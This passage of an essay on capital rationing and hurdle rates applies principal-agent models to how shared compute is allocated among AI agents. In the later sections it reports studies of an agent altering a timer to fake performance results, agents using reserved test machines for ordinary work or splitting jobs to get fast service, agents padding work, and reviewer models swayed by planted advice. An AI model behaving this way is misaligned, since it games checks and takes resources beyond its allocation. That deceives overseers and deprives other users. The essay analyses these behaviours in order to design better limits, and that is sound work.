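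Managers who had used up their budgets early did the reverse, cutting spending by 46 per cent on average in the last month of the year, whatever opportunities they had. Their spending recovered as soon as the new budget arrived. They were more likely to run out early after a rival launched a new product, so some firms probably cut their advertising just when they most needed it. These cuts forgo surplus because of when the budget year ends, and they don't help firms identify padded requests.

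Décaire and Sosyura couldn't see the actual budgets and used the previous year's spending instead, so some managers who appear to have run out may have had a larger budget. Advertising is also easier to speed up or cancel than building a plant, so the effect may be smaller for other investments. In Federal News Network's *Study* (2010), Ramji Balakrishnan, an accounting professor at the University of Iowa, considers the usual stories about wasteful year-end spending inaccurate. The television results suggest that a rush to spend isn't always wasteful, but the other late advertisements in the sample performed worse.

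When headquarters cuts a manager's budget for next year because she returned money, it uses her honesty against her, which is another failure of commitment. *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) finds that headquarters should let her carry over a share of unused funds, though not necessarily all, and in most cases audit only large spending.

A partial carry-over can be enough to persuade her to save, because she may need the money later. Suppose a dollar of useless spending today is worth 30 cents to her, while a dollar that covers a real shortage next year is worth a full dollar. If she expects a 50% chance of a shortage, carrying over 60 cents of each dollar is also worth 30 cents to her, so she will save if she can keep more than that. Headquarters gets the other 40 cents back.

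A carry-over doesn't help a manager who has already run out of money. If headquarters gives her more without checking her request, other managers will learn to run out early too. Headquarters could audit requests for extra money, or let her borrow from next year's budget, which would reduce what she can spend later.

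## Comparing the models with firms and experiments

According to the models, a headquarters that suspects overstated requests should set its hurdle rate above the cost of capital and be stricter where managers gain more from extra resources. Many firms do set high hurdle rates, but they may have other reasons, such as a shortage of managers or hoping to get a better price from suppliers. Researchers have surveyed finance chiefs about these reasons and run laboratory experiments on how much people overstate costs that only they can see.

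### What finance chiefs report about their divisions

In April 2010, Hoang and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the finance chiefs of 992 firms with several lines of business in 11 Western European countries. They received 115 complete answers, a response rate of 11.6 per cent. More than half came from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, though only 31 per cent of the selected firms were based there, and the firms that answered were somewhat larger than the rest. The survey was anonymous, which probably made the answers franker but kept the researchers from checking them against the firms' accounts.

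The answers support the models' starting assumptions. About 71 per cent of the finance chiefs agreed that divisional managers know more about their businesses than headquarters does, and 56 per cent agreed that these managers prefer running large divisions to small ones. Also, 56 per cent said that managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital, and this was more common where managers wanted large divisions (68 per cent, against 40 per cent elsewhere). Only 11 per cent thought their managers would work harder if the division were an independent company. A model in which managers want more capital therefore seems to describe these firms better than one in which they avoid effort, although finance chiefs may notice ambition more easily than a lack of effort.

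Nearly all the firms receive detailed financial forecasts with investment proposals. But 51 per cent of the finance chiefs said the forecasts turn out higher than actual results, and only about a third considered them fairly reliable. The question didn't separate deliberate exaggeration from honest optimism.

Another question was more directly about screening. The researchers asked how important each of nine practices was for getting truthful forecasts, and told respondents to tick "not important" if the firm used a practice for some other reason. Even so, 53 per cent rated a hurdle above the true cost of capital as very or highly important, while 21 per cent rated it as somewhat important or unimportant. Two practices scored higher: linking managers' pay to the performance of the whole firm (73 per cent) and asking for information that headquarters can verify (69 per cent).

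Some of the more refined mechanisms seem to be rare in practice. In the model by Bernardo, Cai and Luo, a manager who reports a better project gets a larger share of her pay from performance, but only 17 per cent of the finance chiefs thought this important for truthful forecasts. Bernardo, Luo and Wang linked favouring weaker divisions to pay incentives. Of the 54 firms that at least sometimes spread capital more evenly than financial criteria suggest, 9 per cent gave a reason of this kind.

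Only 37 per cent of the finance chiefs rated the hurdle rate as very or highly important for allocating capital, which also qualifies the support for high hurdles. The number of answers to each question implies that at least 15 of them valued a raised hurdle as a check on forecasts but didn't rate the hurdle rate that highly for allocating capital. In these firms the hurdle may work mainly by discouraging managers from submitting proposals to headquarters.

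That would also explain why the firms approved 78 per cent of proposals on average. Limits can be strict even when the approval rate is high. In the example with costs between 80 and 120, a manager whose project needs more than 95 has no reason to apply, so headquarters would approve every request it received even though half of the worthwhile projects never went ahead.

### Firms with worse agency problems

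Hoang and colleagues found that high hurdles were less common in firms whose finance chiefs saw more self-interest in divisional managers. They averaged each finance chief's answers to five questions about those managers and split the firms at the median. The opposite should hold if firms use high hurdles to restrain self-interested managers.

| | Fewer agency problems | More agency problems |
|---|---|---|
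| Raised hurdle important for truthful forecasts | 62% | 44% |
| Pay linked to the whole firm important for truthful forecasts | 62% | 84% |
| Verifiable information important for truthful forecasts | 64% | 77% |
| Division's investment limited to its own cash flow | 18% | 41% |
| Average share of investment that needs no central approval | 44% | 32% |

The difference in the first row may be partly due to chance. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the percentages imply groups of 58 and 43 firms. If four more finance chiefs in the second group had rated the hurdle as important, the gap would have halved.

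The measure of agency problems may also help explain this. Three of the five questions asked how managers would behave if they ran their divisions as independent companies, for example whether they would be more entrepreneurial. None asked whether managers exaggerate their forecasts. A firm can therefore score high on this measure without receiving many overstated requests. Causation could also run the other way, since an effective high hurdle rate would leave the finance chief with fewer problems to report.

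Another possibility is that a hurdle rate works badly where managers are least trustworthy. In Antle and Eppen's model, headquarters knows either the cost or the revenue of a project, so the manager can lie about only one of them. If she supplies both figures, she can raise the revenue forecast until the project clears the hurdle. A one-year project that really returns 12 per cent will clear a hurdle of 15 per cent if she adds 2.7 per cent to the expected revenue. With equal payments over ten years, she needs to add 12.6 per cent to each. *WACC and Hurdle Rates*, a chapter in a practitioners' book on corporate finance, warns that raising the hurdle to offset optimistic forecasts typically makes the forecasts more optimistic. This is a practitioner's observation rather than a measured result, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

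A limit on total spending doesn't have this weakness. A division can't raise its cash flow by making a more favourable forecast, so limiting its spending to that cash flow works much like the spending cap in Hu and colleagues' model. Overall, 26 per cent of the firms had such a limit, and it was more than twice as common in firms with worse agency problems (fourth row of the table). These firms also let divisions invest less without approval, and their finance chiefs relied more on headquarters' own strategic information (89 per cent against 76). The answers suggest that headquarters does restrict divisions it distrusts, but by methods that depend less on what the divisions say.

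But a division's cash flow is a poor guide to how much it should invest. Suppose an old division generates 10 million a year and has worthwhile projects that cost 4 million, while a new division generates 2 million and has worthwhile projects that cost 8 million. The firm has exactly enough cash for all of them. If it limits each division to its own cash flow, the new division has to give up 6 million worth of projects, and the old division's manager can spend 6 million on projects that aren't worthwhile. Jensen's oil companies were like the old division, so this limit would not have stopped them from spending on such projects.

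### How large the premium is

The usual figures for American firms, 15 per cent for the hurdle rate and 8 per cent for the cost of capital, come from a survey in October 2003. For *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011) wrote to 4,600 finance chiefs and received 127 answers, a response rate below 3 per cent. Most respondents gave their names, so the researchers could work out the cost of capital for 93 firms from market data instead of relying on the firms' own estimates. The gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital made up about half of the average hurdle rate. A survey by Poterba and Summers 14 years earlier had found a similar median hurdle rate.

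The premium looks smaller when firms estimate their own cost of capital. According to the trade magazine CFO (2017), 306 American finance executives reported an average hurdle rate of 13.6 per cent and an average cost of capital of 10.6 per cent, a gap of 3 points instead of 7. The difference may partly reflect the more than ten years between the surveys, but firms may also be counting part of the premium as cost of capital. Jagannathan and colleagues found that 74 per cent of respondents to the 2003 survey said they used their weighted average cost of capital, the average return that lenders and shareholders require, as their discount rate. Yet the rates they gave were about twice the researchers' estimates of that cost.

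This may explain much of the disagreement about how common the premium is. The Association for Financial Professionals' *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* puts the share of organisations with a hurdle above the cost of capital at 38 per cent, while Barry and colleagues put it at nearly 80. The lower figure covers organisations that go above their calculated cost of capital to account for additional risk. The other 62 per cent use that calculated cost as their standard hurdle. Suppose lenders and shareholders require 8 per cent, but a firm adds 4 points for uncertainty and calls the resulting 12 per cent its cost of capital. It would report no premium, although an outsider would find one of 4 points. The higher figure counts all elevated hurdles, whatever the reason. The two surveys also had different respondents, so only a survey that asked the same firms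 both questions could show how much the wording matters.

Executives sometimes state both their firm's cost of capital and its hurdle rate on conference calls with investors. For example, on a call in its 2014 financial year, the software company Intuit gave a cost of capital of 9 to 9.5 per cent and a hurdle rate of 15 per cent. On calls between 2002 and 2021, listed firms' hurdle rates moved by much less than one point for each one-point change in the cost of capital, so the gap widened as the cost of capital fell. Firms with a wider gap later invested less. That matters for the models, because a hurdle rate that firms stated but did not apply would neither restrain managers nor cause firms to forgo any surplus.

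Screening can account for some of this sluggishness. In the earlier example, a project that brings in 121 next year has a best hurdle of 27.4 per cent when the cost of capital is 10 per cent. If the cost of capital falls to 5 per cent, the best cut-off rises from 95 to about 97.6 and the hurdle drops to 24.0 per cent. So the hurdle should still fall, but by only 3.4 points, because the project's possible costs haven't changed.

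Screening explains a fixed hurdle less well. Suppose a firm keeps its hurdle at 15 per cent while inflation rises from 2 to 6 per cent. After inflation, the hurdle falls from 12.7 to 8.5 per cent, even though the firm's managers have become no more truthful. *Sticky Discount Rates* mentions disciplining divisions and preventing empire-building among the possible reasons firms keep the rate unchanged, but does not examine them.

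### Scarce managers and better projects later

Jagannathan and colleagues attribute high hurdles mainly to operational constraints, above all a shortage of qualified managers. Firms that described themselves as constrained in this way added a larger premium than the others, while firms short of money added a smaller one. Such constraints also mattered to the European finance chiefs, 79 per cent of whom gave great weight to the firm's ability to carry out projects when allocating capital, compared with 70 per cent for net present value. A premium that reflects only the scarcity of managers' time isn't rationing in the strict sense.

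However, a higher hurdle rate is a clumsy way to charge for a manager's time. Suppose two projects would each occupy the same manager for a year, but one costs 1 million and the other 10 million. A premium of 7 percentage points charges the first project 70,000 and the second 700,000, while a firm that only wanted to protect the manager's time would charge both the same amount. The premium works better as a rough price if larger projects take up proportionately more of senior managers' attention.

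A firm with limited capacity may also do better to wait. Suppose it can carry out only one project, and the one on offer has a net present value of 5 and will still be available next year. By then another project will have turned up, equally likely to be worth 2 or 12. If the firm waits, it will end up with 5 or 12, an average of 8.5, which is worth about 7.9 today at a cost of capital of 8 per cent, so it should wait. If the new project were worth 6 or 8 instead, its average value would still be 7, but waiting would be worth only about 6.5. Waiting is worth more when the projects' values differ widely, because the firm can pick the best one.

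Jagannathan and colleagues tested this idea by comparing hurdle rates across firms. The standard measure of market risk explained 10 per cent of the variation, while measures of the value of waiting explained 35 per cent. Fast-growing firms had higher hurdle rates despite a lower cost of capital, as did firms with a lot of cash. In Kellogg Insight, Jagannathan says cash-rich firms "have the flexibility to wait and take the best projects."

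But these firms may also have more reason to screen. Jensen's argument about empire-building also predicts that cash-rich firms need higher hurdles. In the European survey, 61 per cent of firms that had no difficulty raising capital rated a raised hurdle as important for getting truthful forecasts, against 35 per cent of firms that had difficulty. Growth could also be a reason to screen as well as to wait, because headquarters usually finds it harder to judge projects in a new market. The link between cash and high hurdles is therefore weaker evidence for waiting than it first appears.

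Some of the premium may come from top managers' self-interest. Firms in the 2003 survey set higher rates when they faced more risk specific to the firm, which shareholders can avoid by owning shares in other companies. One explanation in Kellogg Insight is that top managers are protecting their careers. Few people blame them for an industry-wide recession, but a failed product makes them look bad. A hurdle raised for that reason would block worthwhile projects without making any division more honest.

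### Bargaining, optimism and projects that just clear the hurdle

A high hurdle may also improve a firm's bargaining position with landowners, suppliers and the owners of companies it wants to buy. Barry and colleagues found that firms with less bargaining power were more likely to add a premium, as were firms with a lower cost of capital. The first result fits their explanation well, since a firm that can dictate its terms has little to gain from a hurdle. Screening explains it less easily, because a firm's bargaining power with its suppliers is weak evidence of how honest its managers are. Rice Business reports that the researchers also used data on investment outcomes and mergers, so their evidence goes beyond what finance chiefs say about their own motives.

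They also found that the returns on completed projects show signs of managers aiming to beat the hurdle. This could happen if managers negotiating a price stop pressing for a lower one once the project clears the hurdle. But Antle and Eppen's model predicts a similar pattern. In the example with a cut-off of 95, every funded project appears to return exactly the hurdle rate of 27.4 per cent, however little it needed. Exaggerated forecasts alone would not produce this pattern in actual returns, because projects with inflated forecasts would tend to fall short of the hurdle.

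The return is the same under bargaining and slack, so telling them apart requires knowing where the money went. If the firm paid 95 for a project that could have cost 85, the extra 10 may have gone to a landowner (bargaining) or into a larger staff than the work required (slack). A study of purchase prices and staffing on projects just above the hurdle could separate the two.

Firms may also raise the hurdle to correct for optimism, but the size of the correction then depends heavily on the length of the project. With a cost of capital of 8 per cent, a project that returns exactly 15 per cent is worth 106.5 for every 100 invested if it pays off after one year, and 133.7 if it pays equal annual amounts for ten years. A 15 per cent hurdle therefore protects the firm against forecasts that are up to 6.5 per cent too high for the one-year project and up to 34 per cent too high for the ten-year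 project. Long forecasts probably contain larger errors, but a firm that wanted to correct them would do better to compare past forecasts with results and mark down new ones accordingly.

The same problem affects screening. Among projects worth 100, a 15 per cent hurdle rejects a one-year project costing more than 94 and a ten-year project costing more than 75. The best cut-off depends on the possible costs of each project and needn't fall with its length, so a single firm-wide hurdle rate could match the models only by coincidence. But a single rate is easy to announce and enforce, which may be why 65 per cent of large firms in the European survey valued a raised hurdle as a check on forecasts, compared with 36 per cent of small ones.

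### Honest reports in the laboratory

The models also assume that a manager will overstate her costs whenever it pays. Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser tested this in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (2001). Participants played managers who reported a project's cost to the firm, and only they knew the true cost. Many gave up money to make an honest or partly honest report. Participants generally didn't lie more when lying paid better, but they were less honest under a contract that left them a smaller share of the surplus.

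Even partial honesty changes the best policy. In the example with costs between 80 and 120, posting an offer of 95 was as good as asking selfish managers for reports. Suppose instead that managers claim only half the slack they could get. If headquarters pays the reported cost up to a ceiling of 95, a manager whose project costs 85 asks for 90. The table compares three ceilings with the posted offer.

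| Policy | Headquarters' gain if managers claim all the slack | Headquarters' gain if managers claim half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Post an offer of 95 | 5.63 | 5.63 |
| Pay the report, up to 95 | 5.63 | 7.03 |
| Pay the report, up to 100 | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Pay the report, up to 110 | 0 | 5.63 |

In the bottom row, headquarters trusts any reported cost up to the project's value. This does no better than the posted offer, even if managers claim only half of the slack. A ceiling of 95 does no worse than the posted offer if managers are selfish, and it saves money if some of them are honest. A ceiling of 100 is best if managers claim half of the slack, and it beats the posted offer if they claim less than seven eighths.

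However, a strict limit could undermine the honesty it relies on. In the experiments, people were less honest when the contract gave them less, and a lower ceiling gives managers less. If managers respond to a ceiling of 95 by claiming all the slack, headquarters' gain falls back to 5.63, while a ceiling of 100 that kept them half honest would bring in 7.50. Laboratory sums are also small compared with a divisional budget, and nobody's promotion depends on them, so headquarters would have to learn from its own records how honest its managers are.

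Hoang and colleagues cite experimental work by Chow and co-authors (2000), who found that auditing results after an investment can produce more truthful reports than other mechanisms. Yet only 44 per cent of the European finance chiefs considered such audits important for this purpose. This may be because auditors can't easily tell a biased forecast from bad luck, or because firms are often unwilling to abandon a project once it is under way.

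### How much of the premium is screening?

It is not yet known how many of the 7 points are due to screening. The motive is common, since 53 per cent of European finance chiefs value a raised hurdle for truthful forecasts, but they didn't say how many points they add for it. Measures of waiting explain 35 per cent of the variation between firms, but a premium that every firm added for screening would not show up in that variation. The most reasonable reading is that screening contributes to the premium in many firms, alongside scarce managers and bargaining, and that the full 7 points would be a poor estimate of the best screening premium.

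The division matters because the forgone surplus rises faster than the premium. Suppose that one-year projects each bring in 108 and that their outlays are evenly spread. At a cost of capital of 8 per cent, each project is worth 100, and a hurdle of 15 per cent excludes those that cost more than 93.9. If screening is the only reason for the premium, the best excluded project would have gained 6.1. If 5 of the 7 points instead reflect real costs, such as managers' time, the true break-even rate is 13 per cent, each project is worth 95.6, and the best excluded one would have gained 1.7. The hurdle then excludes fewer worthwhile projects, and each would have gained less, so the forgone surplus is about one thirteenth as large.

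None of these surveys measures that surplus. They record the hurdle and sometimes the number of proposals, but not what the refused projects would have earned or how many managers never proposed. Barry and colleagues show that the gain from bargaining can exceed the cost of forgone projects, but this result comes from their model, not from a count of actual refusals. The closest evidence is the finding that firms with a wider gap invest less, but it doesn't show how much of the missing investment would have been worthwhile.

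A firm could measure the loss by approving a small random share of the projects below its hurdle and tracking their results. Managers would then have a slight reason to overstate their costs and hope to be selected at random. In the first two-cost example, where headquarters gained 15 on average by refusing the expensive project, funding it one time in twenty would reduce that gain by 0.25. For a firm that makes many similar decisions, that might be a reasonable price for learning what its limit costs.

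## Checking whether the assumptions hold for AI units

A group of AI agents, or AI unit, can be in much the same position as a division. Each agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running programs, and the group draws on a pool of computing power that headquarters owns. Headquarters can measure computing power, or compute, in hours on a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI work) or in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

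AI agents already use a good deal of shared compute. In the July 2026 logs of a Harvard research cluster, people running coding agents made up 19.5 per cent of users but accounted for 42.7 per cent of GPU-hours (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*). Researchers with heavy workloads may be the most likely to use agents, so these figures don't show that the agents asked for too much. Whether a limit would help depends on how closely an AI unit resembles the manager in the models.

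### Do AI agents overstate their needs?

Researchers have not yet measured whether AI units request more compute than they need when the grant depends on the request, so all the evidence is indirect.

The closest test is Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. Ramp sells tools for controlling business spending, so it has an interest in the result. Ramp gave GPT-5.4 a budget of 50,000 tokens for each software repair and a tool for requesting more. The agent never used the tool in over 5,000 turns. Ramp then made the agent choose, once its tokens had run out, between a larger budget and ending its work. It took the larger budget 97 per cent of the time when that was the default, and 79 per cent when the prompt presented the options neutrally.

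An agent that wanted compute for its own sake would probably have asked for more when it could, and a change of wording should not have mattered so much. A simpler explanation is that the agent had instructions to finish the repair and needed more tokens to do it.

Agents compete for compute when their goals give them a reason to. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents, A, B and C, queue for one GPU. Each needed 10 hours and aimed to spend as little as possible, but only 20 hours were available at the low price. An agent that finished part of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. A moved C to the front in four of six trials, and in several logs its stated reason was that it wanted an ally. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to use up the cheap hours, and B could not finish. But each agent's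 need was fixed, so none of them could overstate it.

In Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues' *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), groups of four GPT, Gemini or Grok agents shared an energy reserve, with instructions to keep themselves running as long as possible. They preserved the reserve while demand was sustainable and overdrew it when it refilled too slowly. In both experiments, the motive came from the goal the researchers set.

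Agents can also use too little of the available capacity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two simulated servers. One had recovered, but its status report still listed it as unavailable. All five models tested left capacity unused, even when the agents shared evidence of what was available.

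The evidence on whether AI models are honest is mixed. In *On humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models the same dilemma about biased financial reports, and the models showed a stronger preference for the truth than the people did. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tests agents in a sealed-bid auction where truthful bidding is the best strategy, and finds that whether agents bid truthfully depends on the model.

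Some heavy use of compute looks like habit. In Bai, Huang and colleagues' *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agents attempted each of 500 software repairs four times. In the more expensive attempts, they more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly, and success peaked at intermediate cost. Ramp Labs suggests that training does not reward models for frugality. A charge for compute might restrain a manager who enjoys slack, but it would not change this kind of habit unless someone retrained the model or rewrote its instructions.

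So far, overstatement seems to depend more on an agent's instructions than on any general desire for compute. But the people who write those instructions may want more compute. A research team, for example, can tell its agents to argue for a large allocation, and the models of self-interested managers then apply to the team.

### Units that do not know what they need

The manager in the economic models knows her costs, but AI agents are poor at predicting how much they will use. Bai and colleagues let eight AI models inspect each repair and estimate how many tokens they would need. The best correlation between estimates and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation. All eight tended to guess too low. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models during a task how much more they would need to finish it. Every model underestimated more often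 than it overestimated on each of the four kinds of task.

An AI unit that makes this error has no padding for headquarters to cut. The error also undermines the screening. In the two-cost example, the offer of 80 worked because a division with a cost of 100 declined it. An AI unit that wrongly expects 80 to be enough will accept the offer, spend it and fail to finish. If no unit can tell its cost in advance, headquarters gains 30 half the time and loses 80 the other half, an average loss of 25. Funding every request at 100 would gain 10, even if the units wasted everything they didn't need.

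Telling agents about the limit does not seem to help. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) capped the tokens an agent could use on 136 programming repairs. The cap alone reduced the success rate by 20 percentage points. Agents told about the cap solved 57.9 per cent of the repairs, while agents given the same cap but an unrelated sentence in their instructions solved 60.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents ran on a fairly small open model, but Ramp Labs also found that a live budget counter made no difference in over 14,000 messages from several families of models.

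Headquarters can instead release compute in stages and stop a run that is going badly. Lin and colleagues found that stopping runs when the agent judged the task impossible saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens on failed runs, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings could be larger if agents recognised failure sooner. On runs that eventually failed, agents still mostly predicted success after using 60 per cent of the budget.

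Agents revise their requests when they get clear evidence. When a job ran out of memory on the Harvard cluster, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people. This is another reason to make small grants and let agents ask again.

Poor judgement about how much a project will need also weakens the case for giving an AI unit one limit for several projects. Harris and Raviv's shared limit worked because the manager divided it well. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave models sets of six problems with one budget for each set, and the models failed some problems they had solved separately. When the budget was very tight, they failed mostly because they had used it up on other problems, and when it was looser, they more often stopped after partial progress.

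### What headquarters can observe

Headquarters can watch an AI unit far more closely than it can watch a human manager. Zheng and colleagues recorded how heavily jobs used each GPU and sampled activity on the cluster's shared entry machines five times a second, which was enough to reconstruct what an agent did in each session. Headquarters can also forecast a run's total token use from its early steps. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this without extra calls to a model. In replays of past runs, a budget rule based on its forecasts used 21.3 per cent fewer tokens than a fixed budget at the same completion rate.

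In the audit models, cheap checks let headquarters fund more expensive projects, but not every check on an AI unit is cheap. In Bai and colleagues' tests, an estimate from GPT-5.2 cost less than 6 per cent as much as the repair, while estimates from two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the repair. At that price, headquarters would do better to run the job and measure its cost.

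Logs also record what a unit used, which may differ from what it needed. A trial run has the same weakness. Among four attempts at the same repair, the one that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Experts' estimates of how long a repair would take don't reliably predict token use either. Of the repairs that experts thought would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average repair in the group rated at over an hour.

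Open-ended research may have no fixed compute requirement for headquarters to discover, because an agent chooses each experiment after seeing the result of the last. A small trial can show how much compute one experiment uses, but not how many experiments it will take to find something. Headquarters then has to decide how much the search is worth, much as it would with a human research team.

It's easy to average estimates from several copies of a model, but this reduces only random error, not an error the copies share. Suppose a job needs 100 hours, and each copy's estimate is 30 hours too low on average, with independent random variation of 40 hours (standard deviation). A single estimate then has a root-mean-square error of 50 hours. Averaging 16 estimates reduces that to about 32 hours, and adding more copies can't bring it below 30. Using models from different developers may not remove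 the shared error either, since all five models that Lin and colleagues tested underestimated more often than they overestimated.

Headquarters can correct an error that the copies share by comparing past estimates with past use, provided it has records of similar work. It should also ask for estimates from copies that have no stake in the answer and can't consult the unit, because a copy with the same instruction to win compute has the same reason to exaggerate.

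When the work is too complex for people to review, headquarters may use another model as the reviewer. Ramp Labs had six models decide whether a coding agent that had run out of tokens should get more, based on a summary of its work so far. Half of the 100 runs would have succeeded with more tokens. The reviewers were right 49 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When given each run's true chance of success, they were right every time, so their mistakes came from misjudging the work rather than from the arithmetic.

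The reviewers were also easy to mislead. When the summary included bad advice from a supposed colleague, five of the six models were right no more than 34 per cent of the time. An AI unit that can add its own recommendation to a request could mislead reviewers in the same way. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that agents hold information that is hard for whoever is in charge to observe. Logs and forecasts make this information much easier to observe for routine jobs, but they may help very little with difficult research.

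### What could reward restraint

In Hu and colleagues' model, headquarters could set a higher spending cap if it paid managers to invest less. AI agents have no wages or careers, so headquarters would need another kind of reward. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) describes the usual theoretical solution for shared computing, which is to charge each successful requester the lowest value it could have reported and still been accepted. The requester then gains nothing by exaggerating, but this assumes that it wants to keep its money.

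Artificial money can influence agents whose goal is to save it. In the GPU queue, Huang and colleagues also tried charging $80 for moving another agent forward. A and C then formed only a brief alliance, and fewer runs ended with an agent shut out. Ramp Labs, however, saw no change when it told its coding agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens. A charge written into the instructions may therefore work when saving is the main goal but fail when saving competes with finishing a task.

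Training could have a more lasting effect. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on examples, which raised its accuracy in judging whether it could finish a task from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. The model was still worse at estimating how much it would need. Even after further training with rewards, the range it estimated contained the true amount only 47 per cent of the time. Training with rewards alone failed completely. These results concern accuracy, and nobody has shown that similar training would make an AI unit request less when a larger request would help it.

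Agents can also game a reward for restraint. In *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, an agent that had to make a program run faster altered the timer to report false times. Headquarters should therefore measure compute with a meter the agents can't change. Even then, a unit could save compute by skipping tests or choosing easy tasks, so the reward would also have to depend on the quality of the work.

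Headquarters could also reward accurate reports with better access later. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents' reports determine which of them get the more valuable positions in a group, and an audited scoring rule is meant to make them report what they believe. Units whose estimates turn out to be right could similarly get credit towards later requests, a little like the spending account in Malenko's model.

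Credit restrains only a requester that takes later requests into account, and a coding agent often starts each session with no memory of the last. Headquarters could show the agent its credit balance, but agents have mostly ignored budgets in their instructions. Credit would probably work better on the people who run the unit, because they set the rules for stopping and choose the model. On the same repairs, some models used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

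### Refusing a request while machines stand idle

A firm that refuses a project can keep the money or pay it out to shareholders, but it can't store an unused GPU-hour. If headquarters has refused a request and the machines are idle that night, it seems to give up nothing by granting the spare hours.

In the two-cost example, giving in after a refusal reduced headquarters' gain because divisions with a cost of 80 would hold out for the larger grant. If spare hours are always available soon after a refusal, the average gain falls from 15 to 10, no better than if headquarters funded every request.

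But headquarters loses that much only if it pays the full price for every hour. If the hours would otherwise have gone unused, slack costs little more than electricity, and a limit prevents almost no overpayment. A strict limit is therefore useful when units compete for machines, or when headquarters could rent the hours to someone else. At other times headquarters can relax it, as long as units that use spare hours don't gain a claim to busy ones.

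Headquarters could prevent that by granting spare hours only on condition that it can take them back. Many clusters already put short jobs into gaps in the schedule if this doesn't delay other work. *GFS* (2025), a study of a cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs, describes "spot" tasks, which run on spare machines and are often evicted. Interruptions disrupt long jobs unless the unit saves its progress, and Zheng and colleagues note that agents can lose their accumulated context when a machine restarts. A unit that needs reliable hours would still have to request them under the limit.

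Agents may try to get around this division. Zheng and colleagues saw agents run ordinary work on machines reserved for tests, and they warn that an agent could also split a long job into five-minute pieces to get the fast service meant for short trials, much as a manager splits a project to stay below an approval threshold.

In other ways, software makes a limit easier to enforce. Nabi and colleagues' program blocked any step that might have taken the agent over its cap, and the agent could not persuade it to make an exception. Headquarters loses this advantage if someone can raise the cap on request, or if it leaves the decision to a reviewing model that bad advice can sway.

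### What happens to compute a unit does not need

In Antle and Eppen's model, headquarters loses whatever the manager doesn't need for the project. An AI unit may leave that excess unused. If a grant of 100 is only a ceiling and headquarters takes back the rest, a job that needs 80 uses only 80. Funding every request then yields an average gain of 20, which matches the full-information benchmark, and refusing the larger job would only reduce that gain.

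A unit may also hold on to compute in case it needs it later. *GFS* reports "GPU hoarding", which slows turnover and makes shortages worse. The users there are organisations, but an AI unit with a long-running reservation could do the same. Headquarters can usually detect and reclaim a reserved machine that sits idle. But low use doesn't prove hoarding. In the Harvard data, 78 per cent of GPU jobs left much of the chip's processing power or memory unused, partly because the cluster usually hands out whole GPUs.

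Work that nobody asked for is harder to detect than idle capacity because the machines are busy. Huang and colleagues had one agent divide a market-research report among three others, although two would have been enough. The allocating agent gave the agents overlapping tasks instead of leaving one idle, so a log of the runs would show all three working. In the three trials where the agents could also see the original request, another model rated the duplication at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10.

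The best limit depends on how much unneeded compute is lost in these ways. Suppose the project in the earlier example needs between 80 and 120 hours, with every amount in that range equally likely, and is worth 110 hours. Suppose also that the unit knows how many hours it needs and overstates the number whenever it can. If a share θ of the unneeded hours is lost and the rest comes back, the earlier formula gives a limit of (110 + 80θ) / (1 + θ) hours.

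| Share of unneeded hours lost | Best cut-off | Headquarters' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95 | 5.63 |
| Half | 100 | 7.50 |
| A quarter | 104 | 9.00 |
| None | 110 | 11.25 |

If headquarters meters use accurately and quickly reclaims unused compute, it can fund almost every worthwhile job. If agents fill every grant with extra work, headquarters is back at 95. Nobody has measured what share of their grants AI units fill this way, but headquarters could estimate it by randomly assigning different compute ceilings to similar jobs and comparing what they use and produce.

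### How each assumption affects the limit

The last column shows how the best limit changes if the assumption fails.

| Assumption | For AI units | If it fails, the best limit is |
|---|---|---|
| The requester overstates its need | Unknown, and probably depends on its instructions | Higher, because there is no padding to cut |
| The requester knows its own need | Fails in the tasks tested | Higher, or released in stages, because units accept grants that are too small |
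| Headquarters can't observe the need for routine jobs | Mostly fails | Higher |
| Headquarters can't observe the need for open-ended research | Holds | Higher |
| Headquarters can reward restraint | Unknown | Lower, because only the plain cap is left |
| Headquarters can hold to a refusal when machines are busy | Holds if software enforces the cap | Higher, because waiting units weaken the screening |
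| Headquarters can hold to a refusal when machines are idle | Fails | Higher, because spare hours cost little |
| Unneeded compute is lost | Unknown | Higher, because some of it comes back |

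## Estimating what is lost when compute is rationed below requests

Headquarters can estimate what it loses by rationing compute in four steps. It works out what an hour of compute is worth, estimates how widely the AI units' true needs vary, chooses a limit, and then divides the possible surplus into its own gain, slack and forgone surplus. The first step is fairly easy for money, because headquarters has an estimate of its cost of capital, but harder for compute, because an hour may be worth much more than headquarters pays for it.

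### The shadow price of compute

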